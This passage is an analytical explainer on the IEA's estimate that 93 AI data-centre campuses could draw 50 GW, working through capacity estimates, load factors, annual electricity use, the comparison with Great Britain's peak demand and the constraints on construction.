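The campus at Abilene, Texas, is a suitable example because its developer, Crusoe, announced its size, number of chips and power capacity. Oracle rents the campus and OpenAI uses the computers. In March 2025, Crusoe said the full campus would have eight buildings, about 4 million square feet (370,000 square metres) of floor space and a capacity of 1.2 GW. It designed each building for up to 50,000 Blackwell chips, or up to 400,000 in total.

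At 1.8 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, the whole campus would need

400,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.2 = 864,000 kW = 864 MW.

This is 28% less than the announced 1.2 GW. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the estimate.

| Assumption | Estimated capacity | Difference from 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 chips, 1.8 kW each, PUE of 1.2 | 864 MW | 28% lower |
| 450,000 chips | 972 MW | 19% lower |
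| 1.0 kW per chip | 480 MW | 60% lower |
| 2.5 kW per chip | 1,200 MW | None |
| PUE of 1.1 | 792 MW | 34% lower |
| PUE of 1.4 | 1,008 MW | 16% lower |

The power per chip makes the largest difference. The 1.0 kW in the table is the rated power of a Blackwell chip alone, which leaves out almost half of the power the rack draws. This figure is easy to use by mistake because Nvidia and many journalists quote it. PUE matters less because it varies fairly little across modern AI data centres.

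The gap between 864 MW and 1.2 GW appears to come from six of the eight buildings. Crusoe gave a capacity of more than 200 MW for the two buildings in the first phase, which is close to the 216 MW from the chip calculation. The other six must therefore account for nearly 1,000 MW, or about 165 MW each, even though they are almost the same size as the first two. Crusoe may have designed them for chips that use more power. Alternatively, the 1.2 GW may include a reserve that the computers will rarely or never need.

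Either explanation would make an estimate from floor space inaccurate, even if the analyst measured every roof perfectly. The first two buildings have about 980,000 square feet, or 24.5% of the total. Multiplying this share by the campus's planned capacity gives 294 MW, which is over 40% more than the roughly 200 MW that Crusoe announced for the phase. An analyst who knew only the first phase and scaled it up to 4 million square feet would get about 820 MW, nearly a third below the planned capacity.

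An estimate based on cooling equipment doesn't depend on floor space, but it can be too high if some of the units are spares. With a PUE of 1.2, the computers on a 1.2 GW campus draw about 1,000 MW, and the cooling system has to remove the same amount of heat. Suppose each chiller can remove 1.5 MW. The campus would need about 670 chillers at full load, and with one spare for every five it would have about 800. An analyst who assumed all 800 were needed would estimate the campus's capacity at 1.44 GW, which is 20% too high.

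These results suggest an error of perhaps 20% to 40% for a single campus when the analyst has one good source, and less when several sources agree. Abilene is also an easier case than most, because for many campuses the developer has published little more than a total in gigawatts.

### Errors in the total, and double counting

Large errors for single campuses do not necessarily make the total equally unreliable. If the IEA's estimates were each wrong by about 30%, some too high and some too low, most of the errors would cancel out. For 93 campuses of equal size, the typical error in the total would be

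30% ÷ √93 ≈ 3%,

or about 1.6 GW on a total of 50 GW. The real figure would be somewhat higher because a few very large campuses carry so much of the weight.

Errors that affect every campus in the same direction are much more serious. If the IEA used a figure for power per square metre that was 20% too low, its estimate of present capacity would also be 20% too low, however many campuses it measured. The true capacity would be about 21 GW instead of 17 GW. Confusing IT power with facility power would have a similar effect on the projected total. Developers may also tend to announce round, ambitious numbers, and averaging would not correct for that.

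Double counting could also inflate the total. The same campus can appear in the news under the names of the companies that build it, rent it and use it. Headlines have described Abilene as a project of Crusoe, of Oracle and of OpenAI, and also as Stargate, a name OpenAI uses for campuses in several places. A list compiled from press reports could easily include it twice, which would add 1.2 GW, or 2.4%, to the IEA's total.

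Satellite tracking is good at preventing a campus from being counted twice, since two entries with the same coordinates are obviously the same place. It works less well for phases that developers have announced separately. If one announcement gives the capacity of a new phase and a later one gives the capacity of the whole campus, adding them together counts the new phase twice, and there may be no building yet to reveal the error. On-site power stations create a similar risk. A campus with a 600 MW grid connection and 600 MW of gas turbines may need only 600 MW if the turbines supply power just until the connection is ready.

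## How much electricity 50 GW of capacity would use

If the 93 campuses ran at their full 50 GW all year, they would use 438 TWh. Real data centres draw less than their full capacity, so 260 to 350 TWh a year is a more realistic range once developers have finished the campuses and filled them with servers. The total depends partly on what the IEA includes in "projected capacity", but more on how close to full power the campuses run.

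### What "projected capacity" includes

The 50 GW is most likely facility power at the full planned size of each campus, including existing halls. Press coverage of the Outlook does not specify this, but the April report contains some good clues.

The 50 GW is probably facility power, which includes cooling, rather than IT power alone. In their data tables, Spencer and Singh put the installed capacity of the world's data centres at 114 GW in 2025 and the IT part of it at 82 GW. The ratio is 1.39, close to the average PUE of 1.38 in the same tables, so the 114 GW is facility power. Spencer and Singh also state when a figure leaves out cooling, as with the 20 GW of AI servers that they expect companies to be adding each year by 2030. The comparison with Great Britain makes more sense for facility power too, because a grid has to supply the cooling as well as the computers. However, the figures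 for single campuses probably come from developers, and some of them may have announced IT power.

If the whole 50 GW were IT power, the campuses would need 60 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. They would need about 57 GW at 1.13 and 55 GW at 1.10, the ratios Spencer and Singh use for hyperscale data centres in 2025 and 2030. These ratios are annual averages, and cooling needs the most power on hot afternoons, so the highest load could be somewhat above these figures.

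"Projected" very likely refers to the finished campus rather than to a particular year. In its summary of the April report, the IEA uses "capacity" on its own for what developers have already built. Spencer and Singh describe the planned sizes of the 21 American sites as "nameplate capacity", meaning the capacity each site will have when complete. Journalists give no date for the 50 GW. If the figure covered only capacity expected by 2030, the finished campuses would total more than 50 GW, because some developers plan to keep building after 2030.

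The campuses' planned size should already include the 17 GW of present capacity, so adding it again would count the finished halls twice. The remaining 33 GW would use 289 TWh a year at full load. The table shows how much the result would change under each reading.

| Reading of the 50 GW | Facility power | Use at full load all year |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, existing capacity included (most likely) | 50 GW | 438 TWh |
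| IT power, PUE of 1.1 | 55 GW | 482 TWh |
| IT power, PUE of 1.2 | 60 GW | 526 TWh |
| Facility power, existing 17 GW on top | 67 GW | 587 TWh |

### Why a campus draws less than its capacity

Reliability is one reason data centres may use less than their announced capacity. According to Spencer and Singh, they typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time, which allows between half a minute and five minutes of interruption a year. Operators therefore install spare equipment and leave a margin between the load they expect and the most their connection can deliver. If a developer's announced capacity includes some of this margin, the computers will never use the full amount announced.

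Operators also install servers in stages. A data centre can start with a few rows of racks and add more over months or years. A 500 MW campus that eventually averages 75% of its capacity will use about 3.3 TWh a year. If the operator fills it steadily over the first year, it will use only half as much that year.

This matters a great deal now because most of the campuses' capacity is new. According to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news service Zhitong Finance, the IEA's satellite tracking shows that capacity grew tenfold in two years. The article refers simply to data centre capacity, but it must mean the AI campuses, since the capacity of all data centres grew by less than a fifth in 2025. Tenfold growth in two years means doubling about every seven months, so about half of the 17 GW would be less than seven months old. The factor of ten is probably rounded, because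 the April figures imply that the 21 American sites alone had about 2 GW in mid-2024. But even if growth was slower, many of the halls would still be filling up.

Servers that are in place do not work at their limit all the time either. The IEA's model calculates a server's average power as

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation.

A server that draws at most 10 kW, and 2 kW when idle, would average 7.6 kW at 70% utilisation. Its power falls more slowly than its workload because an idle server still uses electricity. The maximum here is the most the server draws in operation, which Spencer and Singh distinguish from its rated power, especially for AI servers.

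Owners have a strong financial reason to keep idle time short. The IEA puts the price of an AI data centre at $40,000 or more per kilowatt, which is at least $4,000 a year even when spread over ten years, a long life for chips. The electricity to run that kilowatt all year costs about $526 at $60 per megawatt-hour, about the lowest price for large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana. Switching chips off to save electricity would therefore rarely be worthwhile if there were useful work for them to do.

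The average load also depends on the kind of work. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips day and night for weeks, which keeps the average load high even though the load fluctuates. Spencer and Singh describe a block of a data centre used for AI training whose load rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. If such a block spent 80% of its time at 30 MW and the rest at 6 MW, it would average about 25 MW, or 84% of its peak. Some operators smooth these swings by having the chips run pointless calculations during pauses, which raises electricity use.

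When a model answers users, the load depends more on the time of day. The operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour, and some may be little used at night unless the company has other work for them. Spencer and Singh write that AI's energy use has already shifted decisively from training to answering users. That shift alone would tend to lower load factors. AI agents tend to raise them, because they can continue long tasks while nobody is waiting for a reply.

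### Measured and modelled load factors

Spencer and Singh define "capacity utilisation rate" as average load divided by capacity, and "load factor" as average load divided by the highest load a site actually reaches. They give a load factor of 75% to 90%, illustrated with a chart that draws on data for large data centres in the United Kingdom. Multiplying 50 GW by these percentages would overstate electricity use, since many sites never reach their full capacity. For example, a campus that peaks at 80% of its capacity and averages 85% of that peak has an average load of 68% of capacity.

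The most useful measurements come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded largely by American power companies. Spencer and Singh report that the hyperscale sites EPRI examined used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year. Smaller colocation sites, where an operator rents space to customers who bring their own computers, averaged 57%. Spencer and Singh assume 70% when they estimate the cost of running a 1 GW data centre on gas turbines.

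The IEA's model of world demand has much lower values. For hyperscale data centres, average load is 52% of installed capacity in 2025 and 51% in 2030. For data centres of all types, it is 48% in both years. The modellers start from server shipments, estimate how much equipment is in use and how hard it works, and then use the PUE to add cooling and other losses. The model counts only installed equipment, so empty halls cannot explain the low percentages.

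A likelier explanation is that the model divides average load by the rated power of the equipment, while EPRI divides it by the capacity of the grid connection. Servers rarely draw their full rated power, so an operator can safely install servers whose combined rating exceeds the connection's capacity. For example, if equipment with a combined rating of 144 MW shares a 100 MW connection and draws 75 MW on average, its load is 75% of the connection's capacity but only 52% of the equipment's rated power.

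The planned size of a campus is closer to the size of its power supply than to the combined rating of its servers, so EPRI's 75% is probably the better guide to what a full campus would use. It is imperfect because many existing hyperscale sites serve ordinary cloud customers, and AI campuses could draw more power or run less steadily. A range of 60% to 80% seems reasonable for the 93 campuses as a group, with the lower end more likely while many are not yet full.

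### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

One gigawatt of capacity running continuously uses 8.76 TWh a year, so 50 GW at a load factor of 80% would use about 350 TWh a year (50 × 8.76 × 0.8).

| Load factor | Basis | Annual use of 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full load all year | 438 TWh |
| 80% | Top of the range above | 350 TWh |
| 75% | EPRI, hyperscale sites | 329 TWh |
| 70% | Spencer and Singh's assumption for gas-powered sites | 307 TWh |
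| 60% | Bottom of the range above | 263 TWh |
| 57% | EPRI, colocation sites | 250 TWh |
| 51% | IEA model, hyperscale sites in 2030 | 223 TWh |

Each percentage point of load factor adds about 4.4 TWh a year, so moving from 60% to 80% adds 88 TWh. If the 50 GW were IT power alone, a PUE of 1.2 would add 66 TWh a year at a load factor of 75%.

Spencer and Singh's comparison with households does not narrow the range. They estimate that the 21 American sites, with capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW, will each use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households when complete. That is one household per kilowatt of capacity, or 8,760 kWh per household a year if the sites run at full load. An average American household uses about 10,500 kWh, so the sites would have to run above their capacity to use as much as that many American homes. The IEA presumably used a lower household average or rounded.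 At a load factor of 75%, a 600 MW site would use about as much electricity as 375,000 American households.

### Comparison with the growth projected for 2030

Estimates of how much AI will add to data centre electricity use by 2030 differ. One press account of the Outlook gives 350 TWh, but three quarters of the increase in the Outlook is about 386 TWh. The clearest figure from the IEA itself is its April projection that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their use in 2025. That means they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, so the projected increase is more than 310 TWh.

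The 350 TWh is probably three quarters of the increase in the IEA's older projection, which reached 950 TWh. That calculation gives 349 TWh. Loose rounding is a less convincing explanation, because 350 TWh is 68% of the increase in the newer projection, which most people would call two thirds. The figures may also cover slightly different things. For example, AI servers in an ordinary cloud data centre add to AI's electricity use, but the site may not count as AI-focused.

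The 350 TWh is also what 50 GW would use in a year at a load factor of 80%. The two figures match only at that load factor, so the match doesn't show that the 93 campuses account for all of AI's growth.

The match also compares the campuses' total electricity use with an increase from 2025, even though some of the campuses were already running that year. The 21 American sites reached just over 6 GW by January 2026, so all 93 campuses may have averaged about 5 GW over 2025. At 75% of capacity, they would have used about 33 TWh that year, roughly a fifth of what AI-focused data centres used. Other sites therefore accounted for most of AI's electricity use in 2025, and there is little reason to expect those sites to stop growing.

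The capacity figures lead to a similar conclusion. AI accounts for at least 90 GW of the 120 GW of new data centre capacity in O'Sullivan's article. The 93 campuses had perhaps 7 GW at the end of 2025 and could add about 43 GW by reaching their full size, a little under half of the 90 GW. If 90 GW of new capacity uses an extra 386 TWh a year, its average load factor is 49%, close to the values in the IEA's model. Using an 80% load factor for the campuses and about 50% for everything else greatly overstates the campuses' importance.

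A fairer comparison uses the same method on both sides. With the model's 51%, the campuses would use 223 TWh when complete, about 200 TWh more than in 2025. That increase is 52% of the projected growth of 386 TWh. With EPRI's 75%, which may suit the campuses' announced capacities better, the increase would be about 296 TWh, or 77%. Both shares assume that developers finish all 93 campuses and fill them with servers before 2030, so the actual share is likely to be lower. The rest of the growth would come from AI servers in ordinary cloud data centres, sites too small for the IEA's list and campuses not yet announced.

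## Why 50 GW was compared with Great Britain's peak demand

Great Britain's electricity demand peaked at 47.3 GW last winter, so 50 GW is about 6% more than that. The IEA probably chose Great Britain because the two numbers are close and most readers have some sense of the country's size. The comparison is good as a rough measure of power, but figures for the British peak range from 44 GW to 62 GW depending on what they include. The definition that best matches the capacity of the campuses gives one of the higher figures.

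### The winter peak

The 47.3 GW comes from *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs Great Britain's electricity system. Demand reached this level on 5 January 2026, during a short cold spell in a mostly mild winter, and was the highest since March 2018. NESO estimates that the winter's peak would have been 44.2 GW without unusual weather.

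Demand is highest on cold weekdays, usually between about 5 and 7.30pm, when people are cooking and turning on lights at home while many shops and offices are still open. Past winter peaks have come between the first week of December and the first week of February, but never at a weekend or in the fortnight around Christmas.

NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025/26* (October 2025) gave about a 5% chance that demand would exceed 48 GW on at least one day of the winter. A peak of 47.3 GW was therefore near the top of the expected range, and a more typical winter would have peaked in the mid-40s.

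NESO expects a higher peak in winter 2026/27. Its *Winter Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts a margin of spare supply of 5.9 GW, or about 9.5% of peak demand, which implies a peak of about 62 GW. This is about 15 GW above last winter's peak, mostly because the margin uses a broader definition of demand. The UK government's *Statutory Security of Supply Report 2025* (2025) gives NESO's margin for last winter as 6.1 GW, or 10% of the peak, which implies 61 GW on the broader definition, so the expected rise is only about 1 GW.

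The peak has fallen over the longer term, from about 62 GW in 2002, according to National Grid, which ran the system before NESO. Since then, lighting and appliances have become more efficient and Britain has lost much of its heavy industry. Part of the fall also comes from how the peak is measured, because small power plants now supply more electricity through local networks and the national figure leaves it out.

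### What each figure includes

The 47.3 GW figure is NESO's National Demand, the power that British consumers draw from the high-voltage transmission system. It excludes power from embedded generation, the wind farms, solar panels and small gas plants connected to local networks. When one of these generators supplies a nearby factory, National Demand falls, although the factory uses as much electricity as before. Underlying demand includes this local supply.

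Transmission system demand is probably the British measure closest to 50 GW. It is National Demand plus the power stations' own use, exports to other countries, and the electricity used to pump water uphill or charge batteries for storage. At the winter peak, NESO assumes about 0.6 GW for the power stations and 1 GW for exports to Ireland and Northern Ireland. Adding these to the National Demand of 47.3 GW on 5 January gives about 49 GW. The true figure may have been higher, because Great Britain was also exporting to continental Europe for part of that day.

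The 61 and 62 GW figures are for the average cold spell (ACS) peak. NESO calculates this by simulating 30,000 winters with different weather, finding the highest demand in each and taking the median, according to its *Winter Outlook 2026/27* (2026), an early forecast published in June. There is therefore about a 50% chance that a given winter's peak will exceed it. The ACS peak includes demand that embedded generation meets.

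| Measure of the British peak | Peak | 50 GW in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| National Demand in 2025/26, corrected for weather | 44.2 GW | 13% higher |
| National Demand on 5 January 2026 | 47.3 GW | 6% higher |
| Transmission system demand on the same day (estimate) | 49 GW or more | About the same |
| ACS peak for 2025/26 | About 61 GW | 18% lower |
| ACS peak forecast for 2026/27 | About 62 GW | 19% lower |

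NESO's *Request for Information* (2025) is a reply to someone who asked why its winter outlook was based on a peak of around 60 GW but then said that demand would reach 48 GW at most. NESO explained that the 48 GW was National Demand, while the 60 GW also included demand met by embedded generation. The choice of definition changes the peak figure far more than the weather does. In the 2025/26 outlook, a one-in-ten-year cold winter raises the ACS peak by only about 2 GW.

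Underlying demand is the best measure to compare with the campuses' 50 GW, because both include electricity whatever its source. The 50 GW is all the power the campuses could draw, whether from the grid or from gas turbines on the site. This is about four fifths of Great Britain's peak underlying demand. A comparison with National Demand would be consistent only after subtracting the power that the campuses generate for themselves. The IEA's "roughly" is still fair, but the match is not as close as the figures of 50 and 47.3 GW suggest.

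### Great Britain and the United Kingdom

Great Britain consists of England, Scotland and Wales. The United Kingdom also includes Northern Ireland, which shares an electricity grid and a wholesale market with the Republic of Ireland. The Moyle interconnector, an undersea cable with a capacity of 500 MW, links Northern Ireland to Scotland, and NESO treats electricity sent through it as an export.

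Northern Ireland's peak demand is a little under 2 GW. If it coincided with Great Britain's, the peak for the whole United Kingdom last winter would have been about 49 GW. The difference between Great Britain and the United Kingdom therefore matters much less here than the choice between National Demand and underlying demand. Confusing Great Britain with the United Kingdom can still cause small errors, because NESO's peaks are for Great Britain, while government statistics on annual consumption usually cover the United Kingdom. Translations add to the confusion. For example, the Jiemian item on Eastmoney uses the Chinese word 英国, which can mean either Britain or the United Kingdom.

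### The comparison as an argument

Written out in steps, the comparison is a short argument:

1. The 93 campuses could together draw 50 GW.
2. Great Britain's highest load is about 50 GW.
3. Supplying the campuses therefore means serving a load the size of a large country's peak.

The argument assumes that peak demand is what matters to a grid, which is largely true for power lines, transformers and power stations. Storing electricity in bulk for months is very expensive, so spare power in July is little help on a January evening. NESO judges security of supply the same way, by comparing the supply it can rely on with peak demand. Eleven AI campuses of average size would use up this winter's entire margin of 5.9 GW.

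Reliably supplying 50 GW also takes more than 50 GW of power stations. NESO counted 127 GW of supply capacity for last winter, including imports, but expected the equivalent of only 67 GW to be available when the system was under stress. Much of the difference is wind power, which may produce very little on a cold, still evening, so in NESO's example 28 GW of wind farms count for only 3.9 GW. With the British mix of sources, a reliable 50 GW would take about 95 GW of capacity. Gas power stations are more dependable. About 8% of the capacity of Britain's main type of gas plant was unavailable last winter, so 54 GW of these plants could supply 50 GW, before allowing for planned maintenance.

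Peak demand is an imperfect measure of strain on the grid. On 5 January, strong winds produced enough power for Great Britain to export electricity through the peak, and NESO issued no formal warnings about tight supply all winter. A calm evening with demand of 44 GW could have been more difficult. An AI campus that runs day and night adds to demand on calm evenings as well as at the peak.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that the campuses could draw 50 GW at the same time. That figure is the sum of 93 separate maximums, while the British peak is the load of all customers at one moment. The two measures can differ greatly. Great Britain has about 28 million homes, and a typical main fuse allows each to draw at least 14 kW. Those limits add up to nearly 400 GW for homes alone, more than eight times the country's actual peak.

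Data centres run much closer to their limits than homes do, so the error is far smaller for the campuses, though not zero. If every campus peaked at 80% of its capacity, their combined load could not exceed 40 GW, or 85% of last winter's National Demand peak. Their actual combined peak would be lower still, because they would be busiest at different times. The campuses' present capacity is 17 GW, a little over a third of last winter's peak.

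Another objection to the comparison is that no single grid will have to supply the 50 GW. Half of it seems likely to be in the United States, where 25 GW would be about 3% of the summer peak of around 760 GW. Some campuses will also generate part of their own electricity, which reduces the load on the public grid. The campuses may still be hard to supply, because spare power stations in one country can't serve a campus on another continent, and a load that is small for a whole country can be very large for the local network. At its full 5 GW, Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana would draw a tenth as much power as Great Britain does at its peak.

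The size of "a large country's peak" also depends on the country. France has about the same population as Great Britain, but its peak is usually above 80 GW because many French homes have electric heating. Most British homes are heated with gas, which adds little to electricity demand. The 93 campuses' 50 GW is about 60% of the French peak, an equally accurate but less striking comparison.

### Peak demand and annual electricity use

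A country's electricity demand falls at night, at weekends and in summer. NESO's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) therefore covers periods of minimum demand as well as the peak. Most of the equipment at a large AI campus has no such seasonal drop in demand.

Great Britain uses about 310 TWh a year. This is the United Kingdom's total of roughly 320 TWh, from government statistics, less the small share used in Northern Ireland. It includes losses on the network and the energy industry's own use, and about 260 TWh reaches homes, businesses and other final customers. Dividing the 310 TWh by 8.76 gives an average load of about 35 GW. With the ACS peak of 61 GW, Great Britain's load factor is

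35 GW ÷ 61 GW ≈ 58%.

The 61 GW peak is the right one for calculating the load factor because it includes electricity from embedded generation, as the 310 TWh does. The 47.3 GW peak leaves that electricity out, and using it would give a load factor of about 75%, which would make Great Britain's demand look as steady as a large data centre's.

A country with the same pattern of demand as Great Britain and a peak of exactly 50 GW would use

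50 × 8.76 × 0.58 ≈ 254 TWh a year.

At a load factor of 75%, the 93 campuses would use about 329 TWh, or 30% more than that country, and at 80% they would use 38% more. At 60%, the bottom of the likely range, they would use only about 4% more. So the campuses would clearly use more electricity than a country with the same peak only if operators kept them busy for most of the year.

At a load factor of 71%, the campuses would use 310 TWh of electricity a year, the same as Great Britain. That load factor is close to the middle of the likely range of 60% to 80%. Great Britain has a higher underlying peak than the campuses but a less steady load, and these differences roughly cancel out. It is therefore a reasonable comparison for the finished campuses' annual electricity use as well, although the IEA compared only peak power.

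### Three comparisons that are easily confused

Three claims about AI and British electricity circulated in 2026. Two of them include the 50 GW figure, and two are about data centres worldwide.

| What the total covers | Location | Total | British figure used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 93 AI factories when complete | Worldwide | 50 GW | Great Britain's peak demand: 47.3 GW last winter |
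| Growth in AI data centres' electricity use by 2030 | Worldwide | 350 TWh a year | Great Britain's annual consumption: about 310 TWh |
| Power needed by about 140 proposed data centres | United Kingdom | 50 GW | The country's peak demand: 45 GW |

The claim about growth appeared on the same day as the Outlook. *Η «βρώμικη» πλευρά της AI* (Skai, 2026), a Greek broadcaster's summary of a Guardian story, reports that AI data centres will need an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, more than Great Britain's total annual consumption. The comparison is correct, since Great Britain consumes 310 TWh a year and 350 TWh is 13% more. The Outlook's newer projection implies growth of about 386 TWh, which is about a quarter more than Great Britain's consumption.

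The IET's figures for the 140 British schemes imply a peak demand of 45 GW, which is typical of recent winters but lower than the January 2026 peak of 47.3 GW. 50 GW exceeds the January peak by less than 3 GW.

The schemes average about 360 MW each, and developers will almost certainly not build most of them. The total very likely comes from applications for grid connections, which a developer can make long before it has a customer or the money to build. Some developers also apply at several sites when they intend to use only one. In 2025, the British government estimated that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, about an eighth of what the schemes would require. The IEA probably counts only campuses where construction has started, so few of these schemes can be on its list.

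Comparing the British schemes with Britain's peak demand is more meaningful in one respect, because the data centres would be on the same grid. If developers built all 140 and ran them at full power on a winter evening, peak demand would roughly double to 97 GW. Even the government's 6 GW, if it were all new load, would add about 13% to last winter's peak, slightly more than this winter's margin.

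Morales's headline merges the first two claims and applies "an entire Great Britain" to the doubling of data centre demand by 2030. But the projected increase for all data centres is 515 TWh a year, about 1.7 times Great Britain's consumption. The increase for AI alone is 1.1 to 1.2 times that consumption.

If the phrase refers to the campuses instead, "an entire Great Britain" is about right for their final capacity, but "adding" is inaccurate because only 33 GW, or 70% of last winter's peak, is still to be built. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving Great Britain out of its headline. The CDR.cz headline makes the comparison only for the 93 data centres, saying they may need as much power as the whole of Great Britain.

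## How much of the 50 GW is likely to be built

About 17 GW of the 50 GW already exists, and 35 to 46 GW in total by the end of 2030 seems a reasonable estimate. Most of the uncertainty is in later phases that developers have announced but not started. The 93 campuses are further along than the typical data centre project, but they compete with other projects for grid connections, turbines and memory chips.

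### What exists and what is still planned

The IEA has not said how much of the remaining 33 GW is under construction and how much is only planned. O'Sullivan describes all 93 campuses as under construction, which is plausible because all 21 American sites in the April analysis were. But a campus can count as under construction even if work on most of its halls hasn't started, and Epoch AI's split between operating and unfinished sites has the same weakness.

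Spencer and Singh say a data centre takes one to two years to deliver. If a hall takes one year and the campuses' capacity keeps doubling every year, roughly another 17 GW would open by November 2027, and developers would already be working on all of it. Annual doubling is slightly slower than the growth of the 21 American sites up to January.

| Stage in November 2026 | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
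| Built | 17 GW | IEA satellite estimate |
| Under construction | About 17 GW | Estimate from building times |
| Planned only | About 16 GW | The remainder |

The second and third figures could easily be wrong by several gigawatts. More of the capacity is under construction now if halls take two years to build, and less if growth is slowing.

### The pipeline of all data centres

The 93 campuses are a small part of what developers want to build. According to Spencer and Singh, the projects planned at the start of 2026 would at least double the world's commercial data centre capacity of about 80 GW. That figure comes from a market research database. Requests to grid operators are far larger, and those for data centres total 160 GW in Texas alone.

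According to Asianet Newsable, the Outlook identifies Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support. In some major markets, planned projects exceed the local system's current peak demand. Press coverage doesn't include the IEA's figures for the four places, but other sources provide some figures.

| Place | Planned or requested | Peak demand | Ratio |
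|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Over 230 GW of large loads, including 160 GW of data centres (early 2026) | 85 GW | 2.7 |
| Northern Virginia (whole area of the main utility) | About 47 GW of data centres (September 2025) | About 25 GW | 1.9 |
| Denmark | No IEA figure in the coverage | About 7 GW | Unknown |
| Finland | No IEA figure in the coverage | About 15 GW | Unknown |

Texas has the best data because its grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its queue of connection requests. Requests from large electricity users, about three quarters of them data centres, totalled 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The queue grew by about 170 GW in 13 months, twice the highest load the Texas grid has ever carried.

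The figure for Northern Virginia comes from Dominion Energy, the region's main utility, and includes projects at every stage of contracting. Dominion's area covers most of Virginia and part of North Carolina, so the ratio understates the pressure on the few counties where the data centres are. Spencer and Singh found that nearly all of Northern Virginia's planned projects are inside or next to the existing cluster. In Texas, most of the new capacity would form new clusters near energy resources and cities such as Dallas and Houston. This spreads the load but requires more new power lines.

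Denmark and Finland are on the list mainly because their electricity systems are small. Thirteen AI campuses of average size would use as much power as Denmark does at peak demand, and 28 would use as much as Finland does, so a few large proposals can change the outlook for either country. The United Kingdom is in a similar position, with proposals for 50 GW, which the IET compares with a peak demand of 45 GW.

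Grid operators can limit how much gets built. In the Canadian province of Alberta, data centres requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped the total at 1.2 GW. Under the cap, only 7.5% of the requested capacity could go ahead, even if all the applicants were serious.

### Why pipelines overstate what developers will build

A place in the queue costs little compared with what it may be worth. A 500 MW AI campus costs $20 billion to $25 billion, while a 2025 Texas law sets the minimum fee for a first grid study at $100,000. A developer who needs one site can apply at four, see which utility offers the earliest date and drop the other three. Until then, the 500 MW project counts as 2 GW in the queue. The Texas law requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but a second application in Ohio or Virginia would still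 be hard to spot.

Some applicants don't plan to run a data centre. They secure land and a grid connection in the hope of selling both to a technology company. Others want to build but have neither a tenant nor a lender. Lenders and tenants often wait for each other, because banks want a signed lease and tenants want a date for power. Developers also tend to request extra capacity for later expansion. Long waits for a connection make these problems worse, since anyone who might need power in 2032 has to apply now.

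These problems also affect power generation. The Texas queue for new power stations includes 225 GW of wind and solar, far more than companies are likely to build. Spencer and Singh conclude that pipelines alone are a poor guide to future demand, because "only a limited and uncertain share" may go ahead.

Grid operators are trying to remove the weakest projects from their queues by asking for larger deposits, setting deadlines and serving the readiest projects first. In 24 American states, regulators or utilities have approved or proposed special terms for large customers, such as collateral, exit fees and minimum payments for up to 20 years. These measures could shrink queues sharply without changing how many data centres open, so a shorter queue would be weak evidence that the AI boom was ending.

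The IEA probably counts only sites where work has begun. If so, the 93 campuses have mostly passed these tests already, but their later phases may not have. For example, a developer with two halls open and six more announced may have no power contract or customer for the last four, which would make those four about as uncertain as the rest of the pipeline.

### Grid connections, equipment and chips

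Developers can put up a hall faster than they can get most of what it needs to run.

| What is scarce | Waiting time or shortfall |
|---|---|
| Grid connections | Five to ten years in many places |
| Power transformers | Two to three years on average, up to five for the largest |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| Advanced chip packaging | A limit on production in 2025, with no published waiting time |
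| High-bandwidth memory | Short until at least late 2027 |

The wait for a grid connection often includes the time to build new lines and substations. O'Sullivan reports that these take roughly twice as long to build as a data centre, and that wider grid expansion plans can take 10 to 15 years. Partly open campuses must already have some supply, so the wait matters most for their later phases. A finished hall can also stand empty until it is connected.

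Transformers used to arrive within 6 to 12 months, according to O'Sullivan. Campuses need them, as do the substations and power stations that serve them, so a transformer shortage can delay a project at several points. Large companies can order years ahead and pay for priority, which probably helps the 93 campuses and hurts smaller projects.

The turbine shortage is largely a backlog of orders. Customers worldwide ordered about 130 GW of gas turbines in 2025, based on American orders of about 54 GW and a share of nearly 60% for buyers elsewhere. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so that year's orders equal more than two years' output. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously after a long period of weak demand. Siemens Energy, for example, plans to go from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–30. Data centres are only part of the cause, since their developers directly bought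 about 10% of the turbines ordered in America.

Packaging is the last stage of chip production, in which the manufacturer encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. It was a bottleneck in 2025, but memory has since become a bigger one. A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Manufacturers' memory inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later, and bringing a new factory into operation takes about two years.

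Spencer and Singh cite analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The campuses' remaining 33 GW has room for about 27.5 GW of servers at a PUE of 1.2. If the 93 campuses got half of all new AI servers, they could fill that space in a little over two years. If they got only 27%, the share of the world's AI computing power that Epoch's large sites had in July, it would take about four years, until late 2030. Limited memory production could therefore delay the campuses but probably won't prevent developers from finishing them this decade.

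Morales identifies power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck, and this is probably right for the later phases of the 93 campuses. A company can send its chips to whichever site has power, but it can't move a grid connection from Texas to Virginia. A chip shortage limits how much computing the whole industry can add in a year, but which campuses reach their full size depends on the grid.

### On-site gas power

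Many American developers hope to avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. Some plan to run gas turbines until they get a grid connection, then keep them as backup. Others plan to use both turbines and the grid permanently, or to do without the grid.

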